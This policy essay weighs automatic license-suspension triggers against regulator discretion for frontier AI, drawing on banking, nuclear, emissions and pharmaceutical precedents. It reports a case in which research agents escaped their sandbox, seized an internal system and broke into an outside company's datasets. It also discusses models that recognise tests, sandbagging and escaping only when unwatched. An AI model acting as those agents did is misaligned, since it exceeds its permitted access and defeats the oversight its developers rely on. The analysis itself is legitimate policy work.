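Suppose a law suspends a license after three incidents in a year, and that incidents happen independently. A careful developer that averages one incident a year has about an 8% chance of suspension, while a careless one that averages four has about a 76% chance, so the trigger separates them fairly well. But if the careful developer triples its testing and stays just as careful in each test, it will average three incidents a year, and its chance of suspension will rise to 58%. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this problem by counting emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours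 of operation. An AI regulator could count incidents per million hours of agent activity, if developers kept comparable records.

The totals also depend heavily on what counts as an incident. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company had publicly disclosed only 27. Both numbers are far above three, but the total might be zero if the law counted only incidents that injured someone.

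OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). This claim has some support, since The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. A limit of three could therefore suspend the whole industry at once without showing which developer was the most dangerous. It would also be hardest on companies that look for incidents and report them, which gives developers a reason to do less of both.

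### The Hugging Face break-in under each design

The July break-in would not have met a threshold for actual harm. The agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, but there were no reports of deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in under California's frontier AI law, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody had died or been injured, the harm wasn't catastrophic, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. A threshold for threatened harm might have applied, but only if somebody had judged that the agents were likely enough to break into a hospital or a power company next.

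A trigger based on loss of control could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings:

- **May 26:** By this date, agents had gained internet access that they weren't supposed to have. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at around the same time.
- **June 27:** A security alert led staff to agents that were using an internal system to communicate and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
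- **July 5:** Staff found that agents had taken over that system. OpenAI shut it down, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on July 7.

The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. If the June 27 discovery had counted as a loss of control, and OpenAI had been required to report it within 72 hours, an automatic suspension could have started by June 30, 11 days before the break-in. With California's 15-day deadline, it might not have started until July 12, in the middle of the attack. If only the attack on an outside company had counted, the suspension would have started no earlier than July 20, when OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved.

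The earlier the trigger acts, the more harmless events it will catch. On May 12, for example, one agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Suspending a license over that would be absurd. One company had more than 80 incidents, so a trigger this sensitive would suspend models constantly. The law could instead attach a milder consequence to it, requiring the developer to stop the test in which the loss of control happened, and let the regulator decide whether to suspend the model.

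A suspension would also have had to cover the right activity and the right models. Suspending only deployment wouldn't have affected the research model, which OpenAI used internally. Suspending GPT-5.6 Sol would have cut off customers, although METR thinks the filters on the public version would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. An order against the research model alone would not have prevented what happened on July 19, when a different internal model used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain control of part of OpenAI's systems.

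If the trigger is three incidents, the timing of a suspension depends on how someone groups the events. If the internet access in May was the first incident, the takeover of the internal system the second and the break-in the third, the trigger would have suspended the license only after OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents. If every smaller loss of control counted, OpenAI might have reached three well before July. But the agents exploited the same internal system throughout, so OpenAI could also have argued that everything was a single incident.

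If a regulator with discretion had learned of the takeover on July 5, it could have chosen a narrower response, such as barring OpenAI from resuming the hacking tests until the company showed that the agents couldn't get out again. But it would have had to rely on OpenAI's account, and OpenAI says that its incident response leaders didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. METR later needed six days at OpenAI, over three visits, to work out what the agents had done, and it didn't get a nearly complete set of records until the third visit.

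After the break-in, a regulator that had to find an imminent catastrophic risk would have had little time to do so. By July 25 OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model, so the company could have argued that the danger had passed.

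## How developers can game a fixed trigger

Even a threshold that tracks danger well today would probably track it less well once a license depended on it, because developers would try not to cross it and could do so without making their models safer. They could stay just under it, move a violation to another company, leave an incident unrecorded, or pass a test with an unsafe model. Some of this would be fraud, but much of it would be legal.

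### Staying just under the line

Many French labor laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and in 2000 far fewer manufacturers had exactly 50 workers than had 49. Using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* that the burden of these laws was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor. The laws cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained. Part of the loss occurs because productive firms hold back from growing past the threshold (American Economic Association, 2016).

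Those totals depend heavily on the economists' model, and not everyone finds such a large response. Fondation iFRAP, a French think tank, cites an earlier study in which the national statistics office found threshold effects in 2006 data but called them barely perceptible. Some firms may also have had more than 49 workers but declared fewer.

An AI developer could stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations and make the model more capable afterwards. If the law set a threshold of 80% on a capability test, the developer could submit a model that scored 79%. If the developer had really kept the dangerous ability out of the model, the trigger would have worked as intended. But the developer might instead have made little effort to draw out the model's full ability, or trained it to do badly on the test.

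A badly chosen measure makes this easier. As the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, the draft Great American AI Act counted a company as a "frontier developer" only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. The state laws use revenue only to identify large developers. Under the draft, a laboratory with rich investors and no product could have trained a frontier model without taking on any of the duties. In 2025, for example, investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion before it had a product. An established developer could also have moved its riskiest research into a separate company with no customers.

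The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, closed most of this gap. Its basic duties apply once a developer's training run passes 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The bill also counts spending on AI development, however the developer accounts for it. But its heaviest duties still depend partly on revenue, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would apparently not need the licensed auditor whose warning can start an emergency review.

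### Moving the violation to another company

American law requires the health secretary to bar companies convicted of certain crimes from federal health programs, including Medicare and Medicaid, which insure mainly older and poorer Americans. The Social Security Administration's *Exclusion of Certain Individuals and Entities from Participation in Medicare* says the secretary "shall exclude" such companies, so a conviction works much like an automatic trigger. One lawyer called exclusion "a death sentence" for a drug company, according to California Healthline's *Ability of Government To Ban Pharmaceutical Companies From Medicare, Medicaid*.

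In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle charges that it had illegally promoted several drugs. It had promoted one of them, the anti-inflammatory Bextra, for uses that the Food and Drug Administration had declined to approve because of safety concerns. But a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., pleaded guilty instead of Pfizer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History*. Techdirt reports that three other companies sat between the subsidiary and Pfizer in the chain of ownership.

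The subsidiary had little to lose. It had already pleaded guilty in 2007 to offering a kickback, and Pfizer had set it up on the day that Pfizer and prosecutors agreed on that plea. CFO magazine reported that the subsidiary could no longer take part in federal health programs. According to a 2010 CNN report, reposted on Rumble, it had never sold a pill. Pfizer itself kept selling its products to the federal programs after both cases.

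The prosecutors made the agreement believing that a conviction would exclude Pfizer. "If we prosecute Pfizer, they get excluded," said Mike Loucks, who oversaw the investigation. He may have been wrong about the law. *Caution Lights Ahead for Pharmaceutical Settlements* (Carder-Thompson, Loepere and colleagues, 2010) lists violations of food and drug law among the pleas that don't bring mandatory exclusion, and the Bextra plea was for misbranding a drug.

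The drug company Schering-Plough had avoided exclusion this way before Pfizer did. In 2004 it paid $345 million in a pricing case, and an inactive subsidiary pleaded guilty. That same year, Pfizer's Warner-Lambert division admitted illegal marketing "through at least Aug. 20, 1996". Mandatory exclusion for health care fraud covered crimes committed after August 21, 1996, and prosecutors alleged that the marketing had continued beyond that date.

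The law gave the health secretary no choice about exclusion after a conviction, but prosecutors could still choose whom to charge and with what. A harsher automatic consequence gives officials more reason to help a company avoid it, especially if the public depends on the company's products. A legal analysis on Mondaq found that exclusion of drug and device companies "virtually never happens". The threat still put companies under pressure to settle.

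A developer could avoid a fixed trigger by dividing its testing among subsidiaries, each with its own license. Suppose the law suspends a license after three incidents in a year. If a developer had four subsidiaries and each had two incidents, the group would have eight incidents without a suspension.

### Leaving the event unrecorded

An incident count makes developers less willing to report incidents, and it can also discourage them from acting to make an incident less serious. The nuclear industry has argued about this for decades because the regulator counts emergency shutdowns, including those an operator starts by hand. An operator who sees something going wrong should shut the reactor down immediately, but doing so makes the plant's record look worse.

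In 1989 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, complained about this in a letter to the NRC, which Taylor (1989) passed on to the commissioners in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*. INPO found that 37 of the 61 recent NRC assessments it reviewed mentioned automatic shutdowns. It feared that operators would hesitate when a shutdown was necessary. Operators had been slow to shut down reactors in several events since early 1988, but INPO acknowledged that it couldn't directly attribute the delays to pressure from the NRC.

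INPO had better evidence about repairs. An NRC regional office had pressed one plant to reduce its maintenance backlog, and staff became reluctant to file repair requests. When INPO's inspectors visited, an exceptionally large share of the defects they found were missing from the repair system, which presumably made the backlog look smaller than it was. But INPO had an interest in weaker oversight. Taylor replied that NRC staff generally didn't misuse the indicators, though he promised clearer guidance.

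The industry raised the objection again in 2000, and the NRC agreed to test an alternative. NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) describes the alternative as a count of unplanned shutdowns completed within 15 minutes, by whatever method. During the six-month trial, the old and new counts recorded the same eight shutdowns. But when NRC staff reviewed all 92 emergency shutdowns in 2000, they found 13 that the alternative would probably have missed. They also concluded that it did not make operators less hesitant. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) announced that the NRC would keep the old count.

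According to Riti's *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (2026), the NRC still counts both kinds of shutdown and follows up every unplanned one with at least an inspection. The agency can probably tolerate the flawed incentive because a bad count usually brings only more inspections. The threat of losing a license would give operators a much stronger reason to hesitate to shut down. A reactor shutdown is also hard to hide, since the plant stops supplying electricity, while an AI agent can escape from a test without anyone outside the company noticing.

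There is little direct evidence that AI developers under-report incidents, partly because unrecorded incidents can't be counted. California's allegation that OpenAI publicly disclosed only some of its incidents doesn't prove concealment, because the company may have had no duty to publish the others. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a loss of control even if it did no harm. But the July text requires little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It gives the government no power to demand documents about an incident, so officials would find it hard to tell whether a developer that reported few incidents had been careful or had left some unreported.

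Developers might also reduce the count by training their models on the escapes they detect. A model could learn from this not to escape, or to escape only when nobody is watching. Either way, the developer would have fewer incidents to report.

### Passing the test without being safe

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test. In the American cars, the software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The emissions controls worked fully during the test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. This happened even though the regulators had chosen a relevant pollutant, set a reasonable limit and measured emissions accurately in the laboratory.

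Something similar can happen with AI even if the developer doesn't intend it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey by more than 100 experts, found that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use.

A developer could also repeat the test. Suppose each run detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and the runs are independent. If the developer can run the test three times and submit the best result, the model has a 49% chance of passing at least once. A law could require developers to report every run, but someone would have to check that they did.

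### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to use several tests, so that a developer who learns to beat one still has to pass the others. Suppose there are three independent tests, each of which detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The last column shows the results if the developer has learned to beat one of them completely.

| Rule for suspension | Safe models suspended | Dangerous models suspended | Dangerous models suspended if the developer beats one test |
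|---|---|---|---|
| Fail a single test | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| Fail any of three tests | 27% | 99% | 96% |
| Fail at least two of three | 3% | 90% | 64% |

Suspending a license after a failure on any of the three tests is the hardest rule to game, but it would suspend more than a quarter of safe models. Requiring two failures is better than using a single test in every column of the table. Developers would also find three tests harder to predict than one. But real tests would overlap, and a model that could recognize tests in general might pass all three.

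Undisclosed tests deal with that problem more directly. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by driving its cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, so its software didn't detect a test. An AI regulator could keep its test questions secret and sample how a model behaves with real customers. But a developer then couldn't be sure before training, or even before release, that its model would pass. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the abilities it tests and the passing score but not the questions, just as driving examiners publish the required skills but not the route. A developer that wanted to appeal would still need a way to challenge a test it hadn't seen, perhaps before a judge in private.

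Lawmakers can also write an anti-avoidance clause, which covers arrangements that get around a rule. Congress tried this after the drug settlements, when the 2010 health care law required state Medicaid programs to exclude any company that owned or controlled an excluded one. 340B Informed's *Small provision in health care reform law could have a big effect* (2010) predicted that from January 1, 2011, a subsidiary's guilty plea would also exclude its parent. Carder-Thompson and colleagues thought this might give prosecutors more leverage, but might also block settlements or lead the parties to choose other charges.

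The U.S. Congress' *Medicare and Medicaid Extenders Act of 2010* (2010) repealed the provision on December 15, 17 days before it was due to take effect, so it was never tested. The repeal appeared under "technical corrections", and the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Actions to Modify the Affordable Care Act in the 111th-115th Congresses* (2018) lists no replacement. An AI licensing law could count incidents across a whole corporate group, but a suspension would then cover the whole group too, and officials would again be under pressure to find a way around it.

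Broad anti-avoidance clauses also make a rule less certain. American and European law already banned "defeat devices" in cars before the Volkswagen scandal, with exceptions for some controls that protect the engine. European carmakers argued for years that this exception covered software that weakened emissions controls outside a certain temperature range. The EU's highest court largely rejected the argument in 2022. A clause in an AI law against "artificially" lowering a test score would lead to similar disputes, because developers have good reasons to train models not to help with hacking. The FRONTIER Act's clause on later models trained from a suspended one is more specific, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a "substantial part" of the training.

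Protecting people who report violations reduces certainty much less, because the threshold stays the same and only the chance of discovery changes. Whistleblowers' lawsuits started the Pfizer investigation, and six whistleblowers received more than $102 million from the settlement. The draft Great American AI Act would have banned retaliation against employees who report violations. The California and Illinois laws go further by requiring developers to tell covered employees about their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections, although it would let members of the public report incidents.

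A law could also reward developers for reporting themselves. American aviation authorities generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. But if an AI regulator ignored every self-reported incident, a developer could have any number of them without triggering a suspension. As a compromise, the law could count a reported incident once and a concealed one three times. A developer that only wanted to keep its expected count low would then report an incident if it thought the chance of discovery was above one in three. Good protection for whistleblowers might well raise the chance above that level.

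### Gaming a regulator with discretion

Developers can also game a regulator by lobbying or by choosing what to disclose. Volkswagen hid the cause of its cars' high emissions from American regulators for more than a year. After the road tests became public in 2014, it blamed technical problems, and in December it began a recall to fix them. California's regulators tested the repaired cars in 2015 and found that the recall had made little difference. Federal and California regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company could explain the results, and in September 2015 it admitted that it had installed the software.

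Discretion was slow in that case, but it worked because the regulators had evidence from outside the company and could withhold an approval it needed. An automatic trigger tied to the laboratory test would never have caught the cars. In the Pfizer case, however, officials used their discretion to help the company avoid a consequence that Congress had made mandatory.

Every developer can use a loophole in a fixed trigger until lawmakers close it, whereas a misleading explanation works only until the regulator checks it. But gaming a rule tends to leave public traces, while a private conversation that persuades an official to wait another month may leave no record. Anyone can see that the number of French firms drops at 50 employees, or read which Pfizer subsidiary pleaded guilty.

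## Whether regulators act when they should

The American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s is probably the most expensive case of officials delaying action. Savings and loans, also called thrifts, took deposits and made long-term mortgages. When interest rates rose around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and they became insolvent. Regulators could have closed them, but instead cut the capital that a thrift had to hold from 5% to 3% and let hundreds of insolvent thrifts stay open, hoping that rates would fall. This delay, called forbearance, increased the losses because the owners of an insolvent thrift had nothing left to lose, and some of them gambled depositors' money on risky loans.

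The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) reported that the thrift and banking crisis cost the deposit insurance funds more than $125 billion.

Supervisors of ordinary banks also held back. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards and concluded that regulators should have taken stronger action in 37 of them. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. When they used their toughest powers, the banks typically improved, though regulators may have saved those powers for banks that could still recover. GAO wanted a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to act.

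### The triggers Congress adopted in 1991

Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a system that sorts banks into five categories by capital. Capital is roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund lose anything. Most categories depend on three ratios: total capital and core capital, each as a share of assets weighted by risk, and core capital as a share of all assets. The table gives the ratios that applied in 2011, some of which regulators raised in 2015.

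| Category | Total / core / unweighted core capital | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | At least 10%, 6% and 5% | The bank may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | At least 8%, 4% and 4% | The same, with limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8%, 4% or 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, and needs approval to grow or expand |
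| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6%, 3% or 3% | The regulator must take at least one further step, such as making the bank sell shares, shrink or dismiss managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* leaves regulators some choice at every level. When a bank is significantly undercapitalized, for example, they must take at least one step from a long list. Closure is the default at the 90-day limit, but a regulator can do something else if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees and the regulator documents why the alternative would work better.

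At first the system seemed to work well. The number of banks and thrifts in the lowest three categories fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, although GAO attributed part of the fall to a strong economy. The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the system's first serious test.

### How late the triggers fired

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) covers the 569 banks that fell into the lowest three capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and each failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 25 banks failed without reaching a trigger.

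The median loss was 27.7% of assets at the banks that went through the process and 29.1% at the banks that didn't. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, the triggers seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison can't show how many banks the triggers saved by making them hold more capital. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds.

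The triggers came too late because a bank's capital falls only when the bank records its losses, which happens after its loans have gone bad. Nearly half of the 270 banks spent two or fewer quarters below the first threshold before failing, and 40% skipped the undercapitalized category and started in a lower one.

However, the triggers rarely fired at healthy banks. By the end of the period, only 30 of the 569 banks were open, adequately capitalized and off the FDIC's list of problem banks. An earlier trigger would have caught more banks in time, but also more banks that didn't need intervention. In September 2010 there were 860 banks on the problem list, most of which never failed. Regulators could reasonably have been required to do something about each of them, but not to close them all.

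Regulators had the discretion to act sooner, and they often had the information they needed. GAO looked at 252 of the failed banks and found that 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before they failed. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure, and 28% had received none until the last 90. Regulators acted faster as the crisis went on, and those shares fell to about 22% and 8% among banks that failed later.

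The bank evidence doesn't show that triggers work better than discretion. Congress tied the triggers to a measure that moved too late, and before the triggers fired, regulators put off acting much as they had in the 1980s. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers based on earlier signs of trouble. One candidate was bad loans, which at the end of 2007 made up about 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1% at healthy banks.

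The same pattern appeared at Silicon Valley Bank, which counted as well capitalized until it failed in March 2023. Accounting rules had let it leave the fall in value of its bonds out of its regulatory capital. The Federal Reserve's review reported that supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank. In 2024, GAO concluded that the Federal Reserve's lack of enforceable standards for governance and risk management may have delayed more forceful action. Signature Bank failed the same weekend. Under the FDIC's newer guidance, its examiners would have had to consider escalating their concerns as early as 2019, but GAO pointed out that they could still have decided not to. FDIC officials said they intended to change "consider" to "require".

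A count of harmful AI incidents would lag in the same way. The bank evidence supports requiring officials to respond to early warnings, which the seven-day deadline suggested earlier for the Commerce Secretary would do.

### Evidence in favor of discretion

The best experiment on regulatory discretion comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator there to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network.

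Plants in the treatment group, which were assigned extra inspections, were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for violations, Duflo and colleagues reported in a working paper. But these plants only slightly improved their compliance. The random inspections turned up fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose for itself, and the regulator mostly reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters. In the 2014 version, which drew on records of 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary inspection.

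The researchers then built a model to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of less discretion. They found that the regulator concentrated its inspections on suspected polluters. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted, yet in simulations the inspections it assigned cut pollution by three times as much as the same number of random ones.

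That is good evidence that officials know things that a mechanical procedure leaves out. But the threefold figure comes from a simulation comparing discretion with a lottery. An automatic trigger tied to pollution readings would also have singled out the dirtiest plants, if the readings had not been falsified. The study is also mainly about where regulators look, whereas the failures in American banking came after regulators had found a problem.

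Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, examined how California regulators enforced the Clean Water Act. They focused on wastewater treatment plants, which accounted for 73% of violations, according to their presentation of the work. Regulators often punished similar violations differently. They may have been using their expertise, or they may have been favoring some plants.

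To separate the effect of plants' compliance costs from that of regulators' preferences, the study used a period when California began enforcing the rules more strictly. How much each plant improved under the pressure helps show how expensive compliance was for it. The researchers estimated that differences in these costs, not regulators' preferences, explained most of the differences in penalties. An earlier draft by Kang and Silveira calculated that giving regulators the same preferences toward every plant would have reduced the disparities by at most 15%. Taking away regulators' power to tailor penalties would have raised the cost of enforcement and reduced compliance by some plants.

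Suppose preventing violations would cost one town $10,000 and another $100,000. A uniform fine of $20,000 would persuade only the first town to prevent them, while one of $120,000 would persuade both. But the regulator would then have to fine the first town $120,000 after every accidental spill, and large fines are harder to collect and defend. A regulator who knows the towns can set a different fine for each.

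These estimates also depend on a model, this one of what the regulators were trying to achieve. And the regulators were choosing the size of a penalty, which is much easier to adjust than a suspension. The finding therefore supports letting regulators decide the scope and length of a suspension more than it supports letting them decide whether to act at all.

Other studies of American pollution enforcement are less favorable. Two researchers reviewed ten years of federal penalties under the Clean Water Act, and in The Invading Sea (2023), a Florida environmental news site, one of them called the disparities in penalties disturbing. Unequal compliance costs could justify unequal penalties, as in California, but they don't explain every disparity. Washington State University's *EPA criminal sanctions align with area's wealth, not pollution* (2026) reports that counties farther from a criminal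 enforcement office have fewer prosecutions, although distance from an office has nothing to do with how dangerous the pollution is.

### How officials get around automatic penalties

An automatic penalty still leaves room for discretion if someone can waive it. American companies convicted of certain crimes automatically lose some privileges in the securities markets, such as the right to sell new shares without waiting for a review. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can waive the loss for good cause. In May 2015, five of the world's largest banks agreed to plead guilty to crimes connected with rigging currency or interest-rate markets, and the SEC granted them waivers. Commissioner Kara Stein dissented, counting at least 23 earlier waivers of one type for the same five banks in nine years.

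Some waivers are sensible. A crime on a bank's currency desk is weak evidence that its financial statements are unreliable, so the automatic penalty may be a poor fit. But a company that expects a waiver has little reason to fear the penalty. The same problem arises in federal contracting, where GAO notes that fraud or bribery doesn't necessarily require an agency to exclude a contractor, and that an agency head can deal with an excluded contractor for a compelling reason. A government that relied on an AI developer's models for defense would probably find a compelling reason to keep dealing with that developer.

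Prosecutors can also help a company avoid the trigger, as they did for Pfizer, and the case of the bank HSBC suggests that they may do so even when the trigger only starts a review. Federal law requires a national bank's regulator to open a hearing on ending its charter if the bank is convicted of money laundering, but only allows a hearing if the conviction is for inadequate controls. In 2012 HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. Prosecutors charged it with inadequate controls and sanctions violations, but not with laundering, and agreed to suspend the prosecution as part of a $1.9 billion settlement. In 2016, Republican staff of a House committee reported that Justice Department leaders had overruled prosecutors who wanted to go further, because the leaders feared for the financial system.

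Exceptions can improve an automatic penalty too. California requires a minimum fine of $3,000 for each serious water pollution violation, and for the fourth and later violations of certain kinds within six months. Officials can let some small communities spend the money on repairing their treatment plants instead. Treves, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?*, found suggestive evidence that this reduced violations. They also named political pressure as a critical factor that classical deterrence theory leaves out.

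Political pressure can end an automatic penalty. In *Man vs. Machine*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) tested automated fines for breaking water conservation rules in Fresno, California. Smart meters detected violations that human inspectors almost never caught. The share of households punished rose from 0.1% to 14%, and violations fell by 17%. But complaints rose more than tenfold, and the city cancelled the program, which had lost political support because it punished so many people who had previously broken the rules without penalty.

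An AI licensing law would therefore need to specify who can waive an automatic suspension, for how long, and what explanation they must give. Banning waivers would encourage the covert discretion that Sunstein described.

### Capture when the trigger is written and when it is applied

A regulator may hold back because the industry has influenced it. Lincoln Savings, a California thrift, is the best-known example from the 1980s. In April 1987 five senators met the regulators who were investigating it. Lincoln's owner, Charles Keating, had raised more than $1 million for the senators' campaigns and causes. The next month, examiners in San Francisco recommended that the government take over the thrift. Officials in Washington took the case away from them, and the government didn't seize Lincoln until April 1989. Its failure cost taxpayers about $3 billion.

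A trigger would have made that kind of intervention harder, but it would also have given the industry more reason to influence the trigger itself. Thrifts benefited both when regulators cut the capital requirement and when they declined to enforce it. In AI, Anthropic's draft bill proposes the threshold at which the government could stop the company's own models.

There is still little research on AI companies' influence on policy. For a 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over information. The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favored some goals at the expense of others. These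 are informed opinions and don't measure how much lobbying changed any law.

Agenda-setting and advocacy have the most effect when a trigger is being written. Control over information matters both then and when the trigger is applied, because a regulator that depends on a developer's own tests cannot set a good threshold or tell when a model has crossed it.

Capture may be easier to resist when the trigger is written into law, for two reasons. First, legislation attracts opponents, whereas a decision about one company may involve only that company and the regulator. Anthropic, for example, promised to revise its draft soon after it leaked. Second, lawmakers write a statute once, while a regulator may face pressure every week. But AI thresholds will need frequent revision, and every revision gives the industry another chance to influence them. If an agency makes the changes in technical rulemakings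 that few outsiders follow, the industry will also face little opposition.

Lawmakers can reduce capture of the measurement without settling either question. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes a separate study in Gujarat by Duflo and other co-authors, in which auditors whom the factories chose and paid systematically under-reported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less. That supports Anthropic's suggestion of assigning AI evaluators at random. The remedy looks especially useful because a trigger and a regulator both need accurate measurements.

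### The 2026 ruling on independent regulators

Congress used to protect some regulators from political pressure by limiting the president's power to fire them. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

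On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the protection was unconstitutional. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to fire the people who exercise it. It overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection. In a separate case the same day, the Court upheld similar protection for Federal Reserve governors because of that institution's distinct history.

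The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress likely can't protect members of a commission from being fired without cause if the commission exercises executive power. Executive power includes issuing binding rules, deciding cases within the agency and suing in federal court. An AI regulator that suspended licenses would almost certainly be exercising it. The independent oversight body that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023 could still exist, but the president could fire its leaders at will. According to National Law Review, the dissent in *Slaughter* named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies that might be affected.

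The ruling matters less for the bills now in Congress, because most of them give the power to stop a model to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president could already fire. The ruling also doesn't affect state regulators, because it concerns the president's powers over federal officials.

A president could fire an official for trying to suspend a favored company's license, or for refusing to suspend the license of a company the president dislikes. Critics alleged that the government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 was politically motivated. The risk of such pressure strengthens the case for putting the grounds for suspension in a statute, which a president can't repeal alone.

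But an automatic trigger still needs someone to declare that a developer has crossed the threshold, and the president could fire that person too. Congress can't solve this by giving the job to its own auditors at the GAO. The 1985 deficit law let the head of the GAO determine automatic spending cuts, but the Supreme Court struck that part down in 1986 because he was exercising executive power and Congress could remove him.

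Wilf-Townsend suggests giving more of the routine work to private auditors while the government keeps ultimate control. The president couldn't fire an auditor's leadership "by letter on a Friday evening", and long contracts would partly insulate auditors. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that auditors create problems too, and that a badly designed auditing system could be worse than a good public agency.

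In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman proposes separating the measurement of danger from the decision about how to respond. Accredited private organizations would test models, and elected or politically accountable officials would decide whether to stop a model. Published results would make it harder for an administration to ignore a dangerous model, and states could also act on them. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such organizations. One reader asked what would make an administration act on a measurement it disliked. Nothing in the proposal would do so; the law would have to attach a consequence to the measurement, as a presumptive trigger does.

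Congress also keeps its power over procedure. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a commission to have a quorum or a supermajority vote before acting. For AI, requiring a supermajority to suspend a license would encourage forbearance, so it would be better to require one for a waiver. Suppose a five-member commission had to include two members from the minority party, and a license was suspended at a threshold unless four members voted to keep it in force. A waiver would then need at least one minority-party vote. The president could fire members who voted against the waiver, but the license would stay suspended until four members voted to restore it. This would protect against favoritism toward a developer, though not against a false declaration that the developer had crossed the threshold.

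### Five developers instead of thousands of banks

The United States has about five major AI developers, if Meta and xAI count alongside Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It had more than 8,000 banks and thrifts when the financial crisis began.

Forbearance would probably be at least as common in frontier AI, because there are so few companies. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. Every major AI developer is large, and the government depends on several of them. Wilf-Townsend warns that an industry of a few "national champions" would give officials strong reasons to play favorites and make deals, and that companies could use those favors to gain more market power.

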